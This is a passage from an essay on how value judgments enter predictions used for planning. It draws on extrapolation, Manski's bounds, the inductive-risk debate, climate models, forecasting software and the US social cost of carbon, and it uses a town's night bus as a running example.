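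This is less exact than the transport formula and doesn't produce a number. But the formula is useful only to someone who has already thought of the right z. A researcher who corrected the Tamil Nadu results for the age and income of Bangladeshi mothers would still have missed the role of mothers-in-law.

### The extrapolator's circle

Steel thought that planners risk circular reasoning when they try to establish that the supporting factors are in place, a problem he called the *extrapolator's circle*. People extrapolate from one case to another because they can't find out what they want to know by studying the second case directly. To justify the extrapolation, they have to know that the cases are alike in the relevant causal respects. But if they knew that much about the second case, they might already have their answer without the first.

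The easiest approach is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Steel calls this *simple induction*. Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least, since someone who knows nothing about either town has no reason to think they differ.

When a test is possible in the new place, it is sound to treat the result from elsewhere as a hypothesis and test it there. Most of the evidence then comes from the test rather than from the earlier result. Often, though, a test isn't possible.

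Steel himself replies that a partial comparison can be enough. In his method, *comparative process tracing*, researchers follow the causal chain in the case they can study, then compare the two cases only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Comparing a late stage is especially useful if any important earlier difference would show up there.

His main example is aflatoxins, which cause cancer in rats but, as far as researchers had found, not in mice. People exposed to them get more cancer, but that might have another cause, and nobody could ethically run a trial. Researchers compared how the three species process the toxin. The early stage was similar in all three, but at a later stage mice were much better than rats and humans at making the toxin harmless. They also found that the toxin damaged DNA in a similar way in rats and in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that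 the rat was the better guide, without needing to know beforehand whether aflatoxins cause cancer in people.

This seems to break the circle for aflatoxins, but it is harder to apply to a plan. People had already eaten aflatoxins, so there were late stages to compare, whereas a bus that has not yet run has none in this town. Trott also doubts how well the method works in the social sciences, where mechanisms are harder to identify and less stable, and he suspects that many extrapolations there and in biology are premature.

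Still, before a plan starts, planners can check some of the conditions it depends on. Asking who bought the food in Bangladesh would have cost far less than running the programme, and the council can find out how many young people own cars. In this respect the circle is less of a problem than it sounds, because knowing whether one condition holds is much less than knowing the plan's effect. But the planner still has to think of the right condition to check.

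### How much comes from the assumptions?

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes a way to separate what the data establish from what the assumptions add. Suppose a transport ministry has a list of 100 towns that started a night bus. After two years, 60 of them report back, and 42 of those, or 70%, are still running the service. Nobody knows about the other 40. The overall success rate is

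0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × q,

where q is the unknown success rate in the silent towns. If all of those towns gave up, q is 0 and the overall rate is 42%. If they all kept going, q is 1 and the rate is 82%. The data establish that the rate lies between 42% and 82%, and anything narrower comes from an assumption.

The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the towns are missing. A longer list wouldn't narrow it if the same share were missing. With 10,000 towns and 4,000 missing, the range would still be 42% to 82%.

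Researchers commonly assume that data are *missing at random*, which here means that the towns that didn't reply did as well as the others. This assumption gives a single figure, 70%, but is doubtful here because a town that has scrapped its bus has less reason to fill in a form about it. A more cautious researcher might assume only that the towns that didn't reply did no better than the ones that replied, which gives a range of 42% to 70%.

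Manski calls the general pattern the *law of decreasing credibility*: the stronger a researcher's assumptions, the less credible the conclusions. For example, anyone who believes that the silent towns did exactly as well as the others must also believe that they did no better, so that more cautious assumption is at least as credible. The law doesn't determine how credible any particular assumption is, which Manski regards as subjective. It also can't rank two assumptions when neither follows from the other.

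Some assumptions narrow a range a lot without reducing it to one figure. Manski gives the example of three doctors with different records. Taken separately, the records imply that patients' chance of survival is 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If the chance is the same whichever doctor treats the patient, it must lie in all three ranges, which means between 50% and 60%. If the doctors see different kinds of patients, the narrower range may be wrong.

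Changing an assumption can also reverse the conclusion. Manski and Daniel Nagin studied whether sending young offenders in Utah to residential institutions led to more or less reoffending than nonresidential treatment. Without assumptions about how judges chose the sentences, the records supported only weak conclusions. If judges chose whichever sentence made reoffending least likely, the records suggested that sending everyone to an institution would increase crime. If judges sent higher-risk offenders to institutions and the others elsewhere, the same records suggested that this policy would reduce crime.

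The bounds are widest for options that few people have tried, because Manski treats what would have happened under an untaken option as missing data too. Suppose one town in ten has tried a night bus, and it succeeded in half of those. If every town ran one, the share that succeeded could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, because the known successes make up 5% of all towns and the 90% that never tried could all fail or all succeed.

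The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but later thought its results were too extreme to be useful. A council can't do much with a range of 5% to 95% either. However, if its staff then forecast a 70% chance of success, the council can see that the figure depends mostly on how closely they think the other nine-tenths of towns, including its own, resemble the few that have tried the plan.

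## Where do value judgments enter a prediction?

Forecasters have to decide what to say while they are still unsure of their assumptions, and since the 1940s some philosophers have argued that nobody can do this without judging which mistakes would be worse. The argument applies even when an assumption seems to be an ordinary matter of fact that nobody has checked yet, such as whether the town's young people own cars.

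### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known version of the argument. Another philosopher, C. West Churchman, had argued along similar lines in a book five years earlier. Rudner began by setting aside some arguments he thought too weak, such as that scientists choose their problems according to what they care about, or that they have human biases. Opponents could reply that choosing a problem comes before the research, and that good researchers try to keep their biases out of it. He wanted to show that value judgments are part of the research itself:

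1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

For example, people would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they would accept with less certainty that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, and Rudner's reasoning is now known as the argument from inductive risk.

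The same choice arises in routine statistics. A researcher who tests whether a treatment has an effect first picks a significance level, often 5%. At that level, if the treatment does nothing, about one test in twenty will still seem to show an effect. With a stricter level, the test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Rudner quoted a textbook's statement that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

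If the town could easily absorb a loss, its staff might accept the hypothesis that the night bus will carry at least 650 people when they are 60% sure of it. If the town would have to close a clinic to cover the loss, they might want to be 95% sure, even though the evidence is the same. The risk to the clinic affects how much evidence the staff should want before they accept the hypothesis, not how many people will ride.

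If the staff must say yes or no, the argument is hard to resist. Its critics have mostly attacked the first step.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. A physician is deciding whether to give the vaccine to children, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence may be strong enough to justify vaccinating the monkeys but not the children, so whether the laboratory accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe, it will fail one of them. The laboratory could instead tell both how probable it is that the batch is safe, so that each can decide according to what is at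 stake.

The council's staff could do the same by reporting the 40% chance of breaking even that the five towns' record suggests. Under the usual rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value, running the bus makes sense for anyone who thinks success would be more than 1.5 times as good as failure would be bad, because the expected gain and loss are equal at that ratio (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1). The hospital manager may think so and the treasurer may not, but the staff don't have to take sides to report the chance.

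Jeffrey admitted that his proposal had serious difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is given a body of evidence, and such a theory would be hard to use in practice. The proposal also doesn't look much like familiar science, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without assigning them probabilities.

Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply three years earlier. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 40% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 40%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities, but he still considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view.

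Jeffrey's answer seems right about a person's private beliefs. A planner can be 40% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence. His answer is less convincing about a report, because the planner eventually has to stop checking and write down a number for other people to use. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele uses this difference between private and public decisions to revive Rudner's answer.

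The value judgment in choosing a number matters more when the range of reasonable estimates is wide. If the staff could reasonably have said anything from 39% to 41%, the value judgment in writing "40%" is trivial, since hardly anyone's decision would change. A range from 30% to 50% could change the decision, because at 50% the plan is worth trying if success would be better than failure would be bad, while at 30% success would have to be more than 2.3 times as good as failure would be bad.

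### One number from five towns

Councils often ask for a single number, such as how many people will ride. For such forecasts, we can make Rudner's point exact with a *loss function*, a rule for how bad an error is, given its size and direction. Suppose the staff treat the five towns' counts of 380, 450, 600, 820 and 1,250 as equally likely results for their own bus, and choose the forecast with the smallest average loss.

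| How bad an error is | Best forecast | Compared with break-even at 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the square of its size | 700 | Favours the bus |
| Proportional to its size | 600 | Opposes the bus |
| Proportional to its size, with overestimates counting three times as much | 450 | Opposes the bus |
| Proportional to its size, with underestimates counting three times as much | 820 | Favours the bus |

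The forecast that minimizes the sum of the squared errors is the mean. Squaring makes an error of 200 riders count four times as much as an error of 100, so the town with 1,250 riders raises the forecast. If that town had carried 2,250 riders, the mean would have been 900, but the median, which minimizes the sum of the absolute errors, would have stayed at 600.

The last three rows follow from one rule. Let c<sub>o</sub> be the cost of each rider by which the forecast is too high, and c<sub>u</sub> the cost of each rider by which it is too low. Let F(f) be the probability that ridership turns out to be f or less. Now raise the forecast f by one rider. If ridership turns out to be f or less, the overestimate grows by one. Otherwise the underestimate shrinks by one. The expected loss therefore changes by

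c<sub>o</sub> F(f) − c<sub>u</sub> (1 − F(f)).

It pays to keep raising the forecast as long as this is negative. It reaches zero when

F(f) = c<sub>u</sub> / (c<sub>u</sub> + c<sub>o</sub>).

The best forecast is the c<sub>u</sub>/(c<sub>u</sub> + c<sub>o</sub>) *quantile* of ridership, meaning the number that ridership will stay at or below with that probability. If c<sub>u</sub> and c<sub>o</sub> are equal, this is the one-half quantile, or median.

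If an overestimate is three times as bad as an underestimate of the same size, the forecast that minimizes expected loss is the 1/(1 + 3), or one-quarter, quantile. With only five possible results, F jumps from one-fifth at 380 to two-fifths at 450, passing one-quarter, so the forecast is 450. Between 380 and 450, each extra rider in the forecast adds 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 to the expected loss and subtracts 1 × 4/5 = 0.8, so raising the forecast lowers the loss. Just above 450, each extra rider adds 1.2 and subtracts 0.6, so raising it further increases the loss. If an underestimate is three times as bad, the forecast is the three-quarters quantile, which is 820.

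An overestimate means taxpayers pay for empty seats, and an underestimate means the bus is too small for the people waiting. The treasurer may mind an empty seat three times as much as a stranded passenger, the hospital manager may feel the reverse, and the passenger counts can't show which of them is right.

This is a difficulty for anyone who wants one neutral number, but Jeffrey has a good reply. The staff can report all five possible results instead. The council would then see that, at $2 a rider and $1,300 a night, the bus makes an average surplus of $100 but loses money in three of the five results. None of the four forecasts shows this. A council that can offset losses in one year with gains in another may care mainly about the average, while one that can't afford any loss will care more about the 60% chance of losing money.

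Reporting all the results also prevents the council from being cautious twice without knowing it, which can easily happen with a single number. Suppose the staff lower their forecast to 450 because overestimates are expensive, but don't say so. The treasurer assumes 450 is a middling estimate and subtracts another hundred to be careful. The staff could still report 450 if they described it as a figure that the bus has a four in five chance of reaching.

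### Choices made earlier in the research

Jeffrey's proposal works if the staff can leave every value judgment to the council. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, objected that researchers risk error at many points before they have a probability to report, and that the people who use the result never hear about most of these points.

Her main example is research on dioxins, a group of pollutants. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in 1978 in which female rats received different doses for two years, and pathologists then looked for tumours on slides of the rats' livers. A reviewer for the US Environmental Protection Agency re-examined the slides in 1980, and seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists did not always agree with each other and settled their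 disagreements by majority vote.

A pathologist has to decide how to classify the borderline slides. Counting them all as cancerous will miss few tumours but may make dioxins look more dangerous than they are, which leads to needless costs for industry. Counting none of them may make dioxins look too safe, which puts the public at risk. The choice had practical effects, since Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 evaluation.

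Researchers often deal with this sort of problem by hiding from the pathologist which animals received which dose. That wouldn't have worked completely here, because the higher doses also poisoned the liver in ways a pathologist could see on the slide.

The next choice was how to interpret the counts. Rats on the lowest dose didn't have significantly more tumours than rats that received none. There may be a threshold below which dioxins don't cause cancer. But with only 50 rats at each dose, the study was too small to detect a 1% increase, so it may have missed a real harm. A larger study would reduce errors in both directions, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost roughly $3 million.

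Douglas distinguished between direct and indirect roles for values, and didn't think that researchers may believe whatever suits their politics. In an indirect role, a value judgment helps determine how much evidence to demand, given what would happen if the researcher were wrong. In a direct role, it is a reason for the choice. That is proper when researchers refuse to experiment on people without their consent, but not when a pathologist concludes that a slide shows a tumour because he wants stricter regulation. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to enforce, because a pathologist who errs on the side of public health and one who is thinking wishfully may write the same thing about the same slide.

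The council's staff will face similar choices. Suppose they survey residents and estimate that on a typical night 500 people would definitely take the bus and another 300 probably would. The forecast is 500 if they leave out the "probably" group, 800 if they include it and 650 if they count half of it. If the council sees only the forecast, it can't substitute its own judgment for the staff's.

*Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (MacGillivray, 2019) objects that arguments like this one rely on a poor model of risk assessment, treating it as a series of accept-or-reject tests. An assessor can often estimate the size of an effect without declaring whether it is significant. A reply, *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019), grants that this objection works against some versions of the argument but maintains that research involves trade-offs that no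 formal method can resolve.

Another, more practical answer to Douglas is to report the result for each option. A laboratory can publish its tumour count with and without the borderline slides, and the town's staff can give all three survey totals. This is manageable for one or two choices, but ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations, and some forecasts depend on far more than ten choices.

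### Climate models

Climate forecasts are an example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science*, global models in 2020 divided the atmosphere and the oceans into cells about 150 km across. Clouds are much smaller than that, so modellers have to estimate their overall effect from the temperature, humidity and other conditions in each cell, which they can do in several ways. That year, 35 groups submitted 89 versions of their models to an international comparison, though the groups often share assumptions and algorithms.

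The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that nobody can separate the probabilities derived from climate models from the past preferences of the people who built them. As Parker reconstructs his reasoning in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, scientists calculate the probability of, for example, two to three degrees of warming from the spread of results across today's models. That spread depends on what modellers chose to include in the past and how they included it. The evidence often didn't settle these choices, and in Winsberg's view social values then influenced them. Modellers may have preferred one sort of error to another, or worked harder on predicting surface temperature and droughts than on quantities that matter less to people.

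The last step in the argument is that nobody can now correct for these choices. Someone who knows that a medical test gives too many false positives can allow for that when reading a result. To do the same with a climate model, a scientist would need to know how every choice in it affected the output. But other people made many of those choices, sometimes decades ago, and the effect of each depends on the others.

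This last step is the strongest part of the argument, and it is a problem for Jeffrey even if he was right about everything else. A scientist can't provide a probability free of other people's preferences if she can't find out where those preferences had an effect.

Parker thinks Winsberg exaggerates, partly because social values don't necessarily settle the choices that evidence leaves open. A group may add a process to its model because it already has the computer code, because its members are experts on that process, or because a leading group has done it. Majszak (2025), in *Beyond Values*, adds tacit knowledge and intuition to the list. This correction seems fair but only partly reassuring, because a choice made for convenience can still bias the results towards one kind of error. The bias then affects anyone who uses the results, even though it may not reflect anyone's values.

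Parker also points out that careful scientists don't claim the precise probabilities that Winsberg has in mind. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses broad categories. It calls a result "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. In 2007 the panel judged it likely that warming under each scenario would be between 40% below and 60% above the average of the leading models. For an average of 3 degrees, that range is 1.8 to 4.8 degrees. If modellers had represented clouds a little differently, every precise probability would have changed slightly, but few claims would have moved from "likely" to "very likely".

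Parker doesn't claim to have refuted Winsberg, and she thinks Rudner's older point suits climate science particularly well, because scientists still have to judge whether a coarse estimate is accurate enough to give out. Sometimes they publish figures they don't fully endorse. She cites a 2009 report that suggested users could rely on its probability distributions between the 10% and 90% levels, but acknowledged elsewhere that it had left out some significant sources of uncertainty.

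### Hedged advice

In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended the ideal of value-free science by extending Jeffrey's reply. He argued that advisers can weaken their claims until they are sure of them. For instance, they can give a range, report what several models imply, say that they can't rule something out, or make a claim conditional on an assumption. They then don't have to produce probabilities or choose between plain claims such as "dioxins are safe at this dose" and "dioxins are not safe at this dose".

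Douglas objected that a statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong, so advisers still have to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replied that they can go on hedging until the statement is as well established as the fact that coal burns. It might still be false, he argued, but decision-makers don't need to worry about that. If advisers know nothing about an option's effects, they can say so, and that statement will be true. His main example was the IPCC, which instructs its authors to use numbers only where their understanding supports them.

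For the night bus, the staff might write, "If our town does no worse than the worst of the five and no better than the best, between 380 and 1,250 people will ride each night." Manski's range of 42% to 82% for the success of night buses works the same way. Neither range requires choosing a loss function, and both leave the decision about risk to the council.

Betz's view has democratic appeal, since voters can remove councillors but not statisticians. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* argues on related grounds that advisers should hedge when a plain claim would depend on evaluative standards that few people share.

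But the range of 380 to 1,250 includes the break-even figure of 650, so the council can't tell from it whether the bus will pay for itself. The range may accurately reflect what anyone knows. The staff could say a bit more, at some risk of being wrong. Whether the extra information is worth that risk is the kind of question Rudner raised.

Staff also have many true hedged statements to choose from. "We can't rule out 1,250 riders" and "We can't rule out 380 riders" are equally well supported, but a councillor who hears only one of them will get the wrong idea. Even when the staff give both ends of the range, readers may drop the hedge or misunderstand it. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the panel still needs to "translate" its claims.

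*Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a position in between that seems about right. Scientists can meet Jeffrey's ideal when their methods add little uncertainty about the uncertainty, and when nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate what they report. Climate science doesn't meet these conditions. The night bus case comes closer, because the council can read the five towns' figures on one page and ask how its staff used them, but it still has to consider how similar those towns are to its own.

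### Choosing what to predict

Value judgments enter into choosing the question as well as answering it. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science‑Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, holds that values are essential for deciding which questions are significant and which evidence is relevant, and that society rather than scientists should make those decisions.

The staff have to decide which outcome to measure. They have been predicting the number of riders, partly because riders are easy to count. The hospital manager cares more about how many nurses get home safely, and a bus full of students could raise ridership without changing that number.

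Forecasters also have to decide whose outcomes to include. Suppose a bus service saves its riders $1,500 a night in taxi fares, and taxi drivers lose the same amount. A forecast that covers only the riders shows a gain, which disappears when the drivers' losses are included.

The evaluator also has to choose how far ahead to look. If the bus will carry 500 people a night in its first year and 750 in its third, a first-year forecast is below break-even and a third-year forecast is above it. Anyone who adds up benefits over several years also needs a discount rate, which determines how much less a later benefit counts than an immediate one.

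The staff also have to choose what to compare the bus with. Of 600 nightly riders, perhaps 350 would have walked or taken a taxi and 250 would have stayed at home. Compared with doing nothing, the bus leads to 250 extra trips out. If a taxi subsidy would have led to 200 extra trips, the bus leads to only 50 more than the subsidy.

The answers are still true or false, regardless of why anyone asks. The council risks mistaking the answer to one question for the answer to another, for example by treating a forecast of ridership as a forecast of how much good the bus will do.

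Sometimes the value judgment is in the words of the forecast. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term *mixed claims* for empirical claims with at least one term whose definition depends on a value judgment. An example is "The night bus will reduce isolation among shift workers." Suppose that after a year the workers go out more often but feel just as lonely. The forecast was right if isolation means rarely going out, but wrong if it means loneliness. Once the staff have chosen a definition, they can test the claim like any other, but choosing one requires a view about what is bad about being isolated. "Safe", "affordable" and "reliable" can raise the same problem.

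### Influence and necessity

Henschen notes in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* that many theorists accept that value judgments do operate when scientists justify their claims, and that the dispute is over whether they have to. For a plan, one way to tell the difference is to imagine that the council knew exactly how many people would ride.

If the number were known to be 600, all four rules in the table would give a forecast of 600, because there would be no errors to weigh. Nobody would need to decide how much evidence is enough, or how to count the people who said they would "probably" ride. Values may well have influenced these choices while the staff were unsure, but so might convenience or habit, and better evidence would have made the choices unnecessary.

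The council would still have to decide whether the taxi drivers' losses count, whether to judge the bus by its riders or by its nurses, and whether 600 riders are worth $36,500 a year. Evidence can inform these decisions, for instance by showing how much the drivers would lose, but the council can settle them only by making value judgments.

Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, argues that researchers should minimise, but not exclude, the influence of values from outside science when they accept or reject claims. That is sensible advice for choosing between two ways of reading a survey, but it would make no sense for deciding whether the taxi drivers count, because the council can't decide that without values.

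The weights in a loss function are hard to classify as either part of the prediction or part of the value judgment. Whether an empty seat is three times as bad as a stranded passenger is a value judgment, but the answer matters to the forecast only while turnout is unknown.

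## What happens to these judgments when a program makes the prediction?

A councillor can ask the council's staff how they weighed empty seats against stranded passengers. When a program makes the forecast, somebody has still made that choice and many others, but it may have been a software designer in another country, years before the town considered a night bus.

### From assumption to premise

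Suppose the staff buy a program that forecasts ridership. Its number might reach the council like this:

1. The designer chooses what to predict, which is the number of people who board each night.
2. The staff choose the data and enter the counts from the five towns.
3. The designer chooses the assumptions that connect the data to a new town. This program gives each of the five towns equal weight.
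4. The designer sets defaults, which apply unless a user changes them. By default, the program minimises the squared error.
5. The program returns 700, the average of the five counts.
6. The staff write in their report, "The night bus will carry 700 people a night."

That last sentence is now the factual-instrumental premise of an argument for the bus. In Mann's standard form, the premise is that the plan produces the effect given conditions C. The program's assumption that this town is like the other five belongs in C, but the councillors see only the effect. They also don't see that the program would have returned 600, which is below break-even, if its default had been to minimize the average size of the error.

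This can happen without anyone lying. Someone has to choose an outcome, and a program without defaults would be tedious to use. The staff may never have opened the settings menu.

The number also meets Rittel's test for a measurement, since any two clerks who run the program on the same data will get 700. But they agree because they both rely on the designer's judgments.

Whether the councillors can find out what those judgments were depends a great deal on the kind of program.

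### Planners that start from the effects

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal. The user describes the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. In a widely used format, each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before anyone can take it, and *effects*, which hold afterwards. For the bus, a user might enter:

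- Action: run the night bus.
- Preconditions: the town has a bus and a driver.
- Effects: the nurses get home, and the town has $1,300 less.

If the goal is for the nurses to get home, the planner will return the plan "run the night bus" and can prove that the goal follows from the description it was given. But a person typed in the claim that the bus gets the nurses home, and the planner didn't check it. The planner contributes the search, which is valuable when there are thousands of actions and their order matters.

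Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, criticised their own field for working harder on search than on the quality of these predictions. One of their examples is the port of Bremen, which handles cars arriving by ship. A planner could describe the whole operation in six steps: unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat and deliver. This description is correct as far as it goes, and anyone could write it by hand, but it leaves out damaged cars, unavailable storage areas and late trucks.

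These planners also generally rely on a *closed-world assumption*, under which the description contains or implies every fact about the world. If nobody enters that the bus will wake people up, the planner proceeds as if it won't. Leaving out a side effect is therefore equivalent to predicting that it won't happen.

Other planners simulate a plan before carrying it out. *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior* (McDermott, 1992) describes one for a simulated robot that fetched balls and boxes and sometimes failed to grasp them. The planner generated several scenarios of how each plan might go. It scored each scenario by adding up the values the user had attached to the completed jobs and subtracting a penalty for the resources used, and it preferred the plan with the highest average score. McDermott stated the judgments behind the score openly. Time was the only resource penalized,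 every job had the same value, and averaging ignored any aversion to risk. These judgments are harmless when a robot is moving balls, but a council that scored plans this way would count a student's trip home as equal to a nurse's, and might accept an even chance of having to close the clinic if the average score was high.

A program could also assemble a whole planning argument. *The necessity of information technology assistance*, an essay on software for public debates about plans, describes how a program might search stored contributions for the claims that A produces B in conditions C, that people ought to pursue B, and that C holds, then combine them into the conclusion that A ought to go ahead. The first claim might come from a study of another town and the second from a residents' group that had never heard of A. The conclusion would have no author, so it would be unclear whom to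 ask about it.

### Simulations that seem to settle things

In a simulation, the modeller enters equations for how the parts of a system affect each other, and the computer calculates what follows over time. The modeller still decides what goes into the simulation, but the results can surprise even them, so it can be informative in a way that a typed-in effect can't.

Mann pointed out that modellers stop adding parts to a system where the connections seem too weak to matter, and that different people would stop in different places. Modellers also choose which variables to plot. The first run usually predicts what will happen if nobody does anything, and people judge how serious the problem is by how bad the plotted curves look. They are then tempted to choose whichever plan improves the curves most. Nobody has had to argue that these were the right variables to plot. Mann complained that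 the curves make disputes look settled when the modellers have left them out.

Suppose the council sees a simulated curve of night bus ridership rising over five years. A resident on the route could accept the curve and still oppose the bus because he is worried about his sleep, which the curve doesn't show. Mann thinks adding a cost-benefit analysis doesn't necessarily help, because it merges everyone's different judgments into one total.

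Mann doesn't offer evidence that people read curves this way, and a modeller could plot sleep as well as riders. But a number that the US government used for over a decade illustrates his point about totals.

### The social cost of carbon

US agencies are supposed to compare the costs and benefits of their major regulations. To include climate change, they use the *social cost of carbon*, a dollar estimate of the total harm done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide emitted in a given year, including damage to crops, health and property. An agency multiplies it by the number of tons a rule would prevent. If a rule costs $20 million and prevents a million tons, it is worthwhile at $50 a ton but not at $7 a ton, unless it has other benefits.

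The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) describes how officials from a dozen agencies and White House offices produced the first consistent set of values. They used three economic models of climate change, called DICE, PAGE and FUND. Each one converts emissions into concentrations of greenhouse gases, concentrations into warming, and warming into economic damage year by year. The last step is to discount each year's damage to a present value. If r is the annual discount rate, damage of D dollars in t years has a present value of

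D / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>.

Damage of $1,000 in a hundred years is worth $138 today at a discount rate of 2%, $52 at 3%, $7.60 at 5% and $1.15 at 7%.

Before the group met, agencies had used very different numbers. In one fuel economy rule, the Department of Transportation used $2 a ton for harm within the United States and $33 for harm worldwide. The group's interim values in 2009 included a central value of $19, which the group chose because it lay between two other estimates, $5 and $33.

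For the 2010 values, the group combined the three models with five scenarios for the economy and emissions and three discount rates, which produced 45 probability distributions (Kopits, 2013). The group gave the models and scenarios equal weight and reduced the results to four official values. For a ton emitted in 2010, these were $5, $21 and $35 at discount rates of 5%, 3% and 2.5%, plus $65 to represent worse-than-expected damage. The group called $21 the central value but urged agencies to consider the whole range. It also warned that any such estimate raises serious questions of "science, economics, and ethics" and should be treated as provisional.

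The official values have since changed several times, often for more than one reason at once. The comparisons below keep most other things the same, so they give a rough idea of how much each reason mattered.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Value per ton | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 and 2013 | 2020 emissions, 3% rate, 2007 dollars | $26 → $43 | New versions of the models |
| Before and after the 2017 change of policy | 2020 emissions, 3% rate, 2018 dollars | $50 → $7 | Domestic harm only |
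| Two values in one 2019 rule | Domestic harm, 2016 dollars | $8 → $1 | 7% rate instead of 3% |
| 2021 and 2023 | 2030 emissions, 2.5% rate, 2020 dollars | $89 → $140 | New science and methods |
| Two of the 2023 values | 2030 emissions, 2020 dollars | $140 → $380 | 1.5% rate instead of 2.5% |

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon raised its values in 2013 after the developers had updated all three models. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2013), the new versions had already appeared in peer-reviewed research.

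In 2017 President Trump disbanded the group, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced new values. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the EPA had used the same models but changed two assumptions. The EPA counted only harm within the United States, and it used discount rates of 3% and 7% instead of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. The first change alone reduced the value to about a seventh of what it had been.

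According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), these lower values contributed to several decisions to repeal or weaken earlier rules. The Biden administration restored the previous values in 2021, adjusted for inflation, and in 2023 the EPA replaced them with higher ones based on newer research and lower discount rates.

New models and methods raised the value by about 60% each time, while changing the discount rate or the geographic scope could change it by a factor of seven or eight. Some of the rise from $89 to $140 may not be due to new science, because the EPA also revised its approach to discounting in 2023. Still, the largest differences came from assumptions that can't be settled by measuring the climate.

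Whether to count harm abroad depends partly on facts, as well as on whose losses matter. Harm in other countries can affect Americans, and if the United States counts harm to other countries, they may do the same in return. Kingdon and Rennert, of the research institute Resources for the Future, objected that the EPA's method ignored both effects. People who favour a domestic figure doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine noted that nobody had designed or calibrated the models to estimate domestic harm separately.

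### Where does a discount rate come from?

A discount rate may be a single cell in a spreadsheet, but economists have argued for decades about what to put in it. Many of them start from a formula that goes back to the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg.

Here g is how fast people's consumption will grow, η is how quickly the value of an extra dollar to people falls as they get richer, and δ is how much less their wellbeing counts for each year further in the future.

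Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who created the DICE model, preferred a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of about 2%, which gives 5.5%. Damage of $1,000 in a hundred years is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and $4.73 at Nordhaus's.

Stern argued on ethical grounds that people don't matter less because they are born later. He kept the 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first. Nordhaus objected that Stern's rate was far below the returns people get on investments, and chose his own numbers to match those returns. If other investments earn 5.5%, a government that spends money on emission cuts earning 1.4% leaves future people poorer than it could have.

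This is a good argument if somebody will invest the money and pass on the proceeds to the people whose farms flood in 2126, but nobody has set up a fund to do so. Defenders of Stern's approach add that market rates reflect what living people do with their own money, and people who haven't been born can't take part in markets.

There is also no single market rate to look up. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, set two default discount rates in its Circular A-4 guidance: 7%, the average return on private capital, and 3%, based on interest on government bonds. Interest rates had fallen by the time OMB revised the circular in 2023, and it recommended 2% for long-term effects. The National Academies had already criticised the 2003 version for dealing inadequately with long-term effects.

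Last year's bond yield is an observed fact, and future growth is a prediction. The claim that a government should weigh future people's losses as today's investors weigh their own is a value judgment, which market data can't establish. People who choose a discount rate on ethical grounds still have to consider markets, because whether the money would do more good elsewhere is largely a factual question. A discount rate therefore contains both a prediction and a value judgment, and someone who sees only "3%" can't separate them.

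### The United States stops publishing a value

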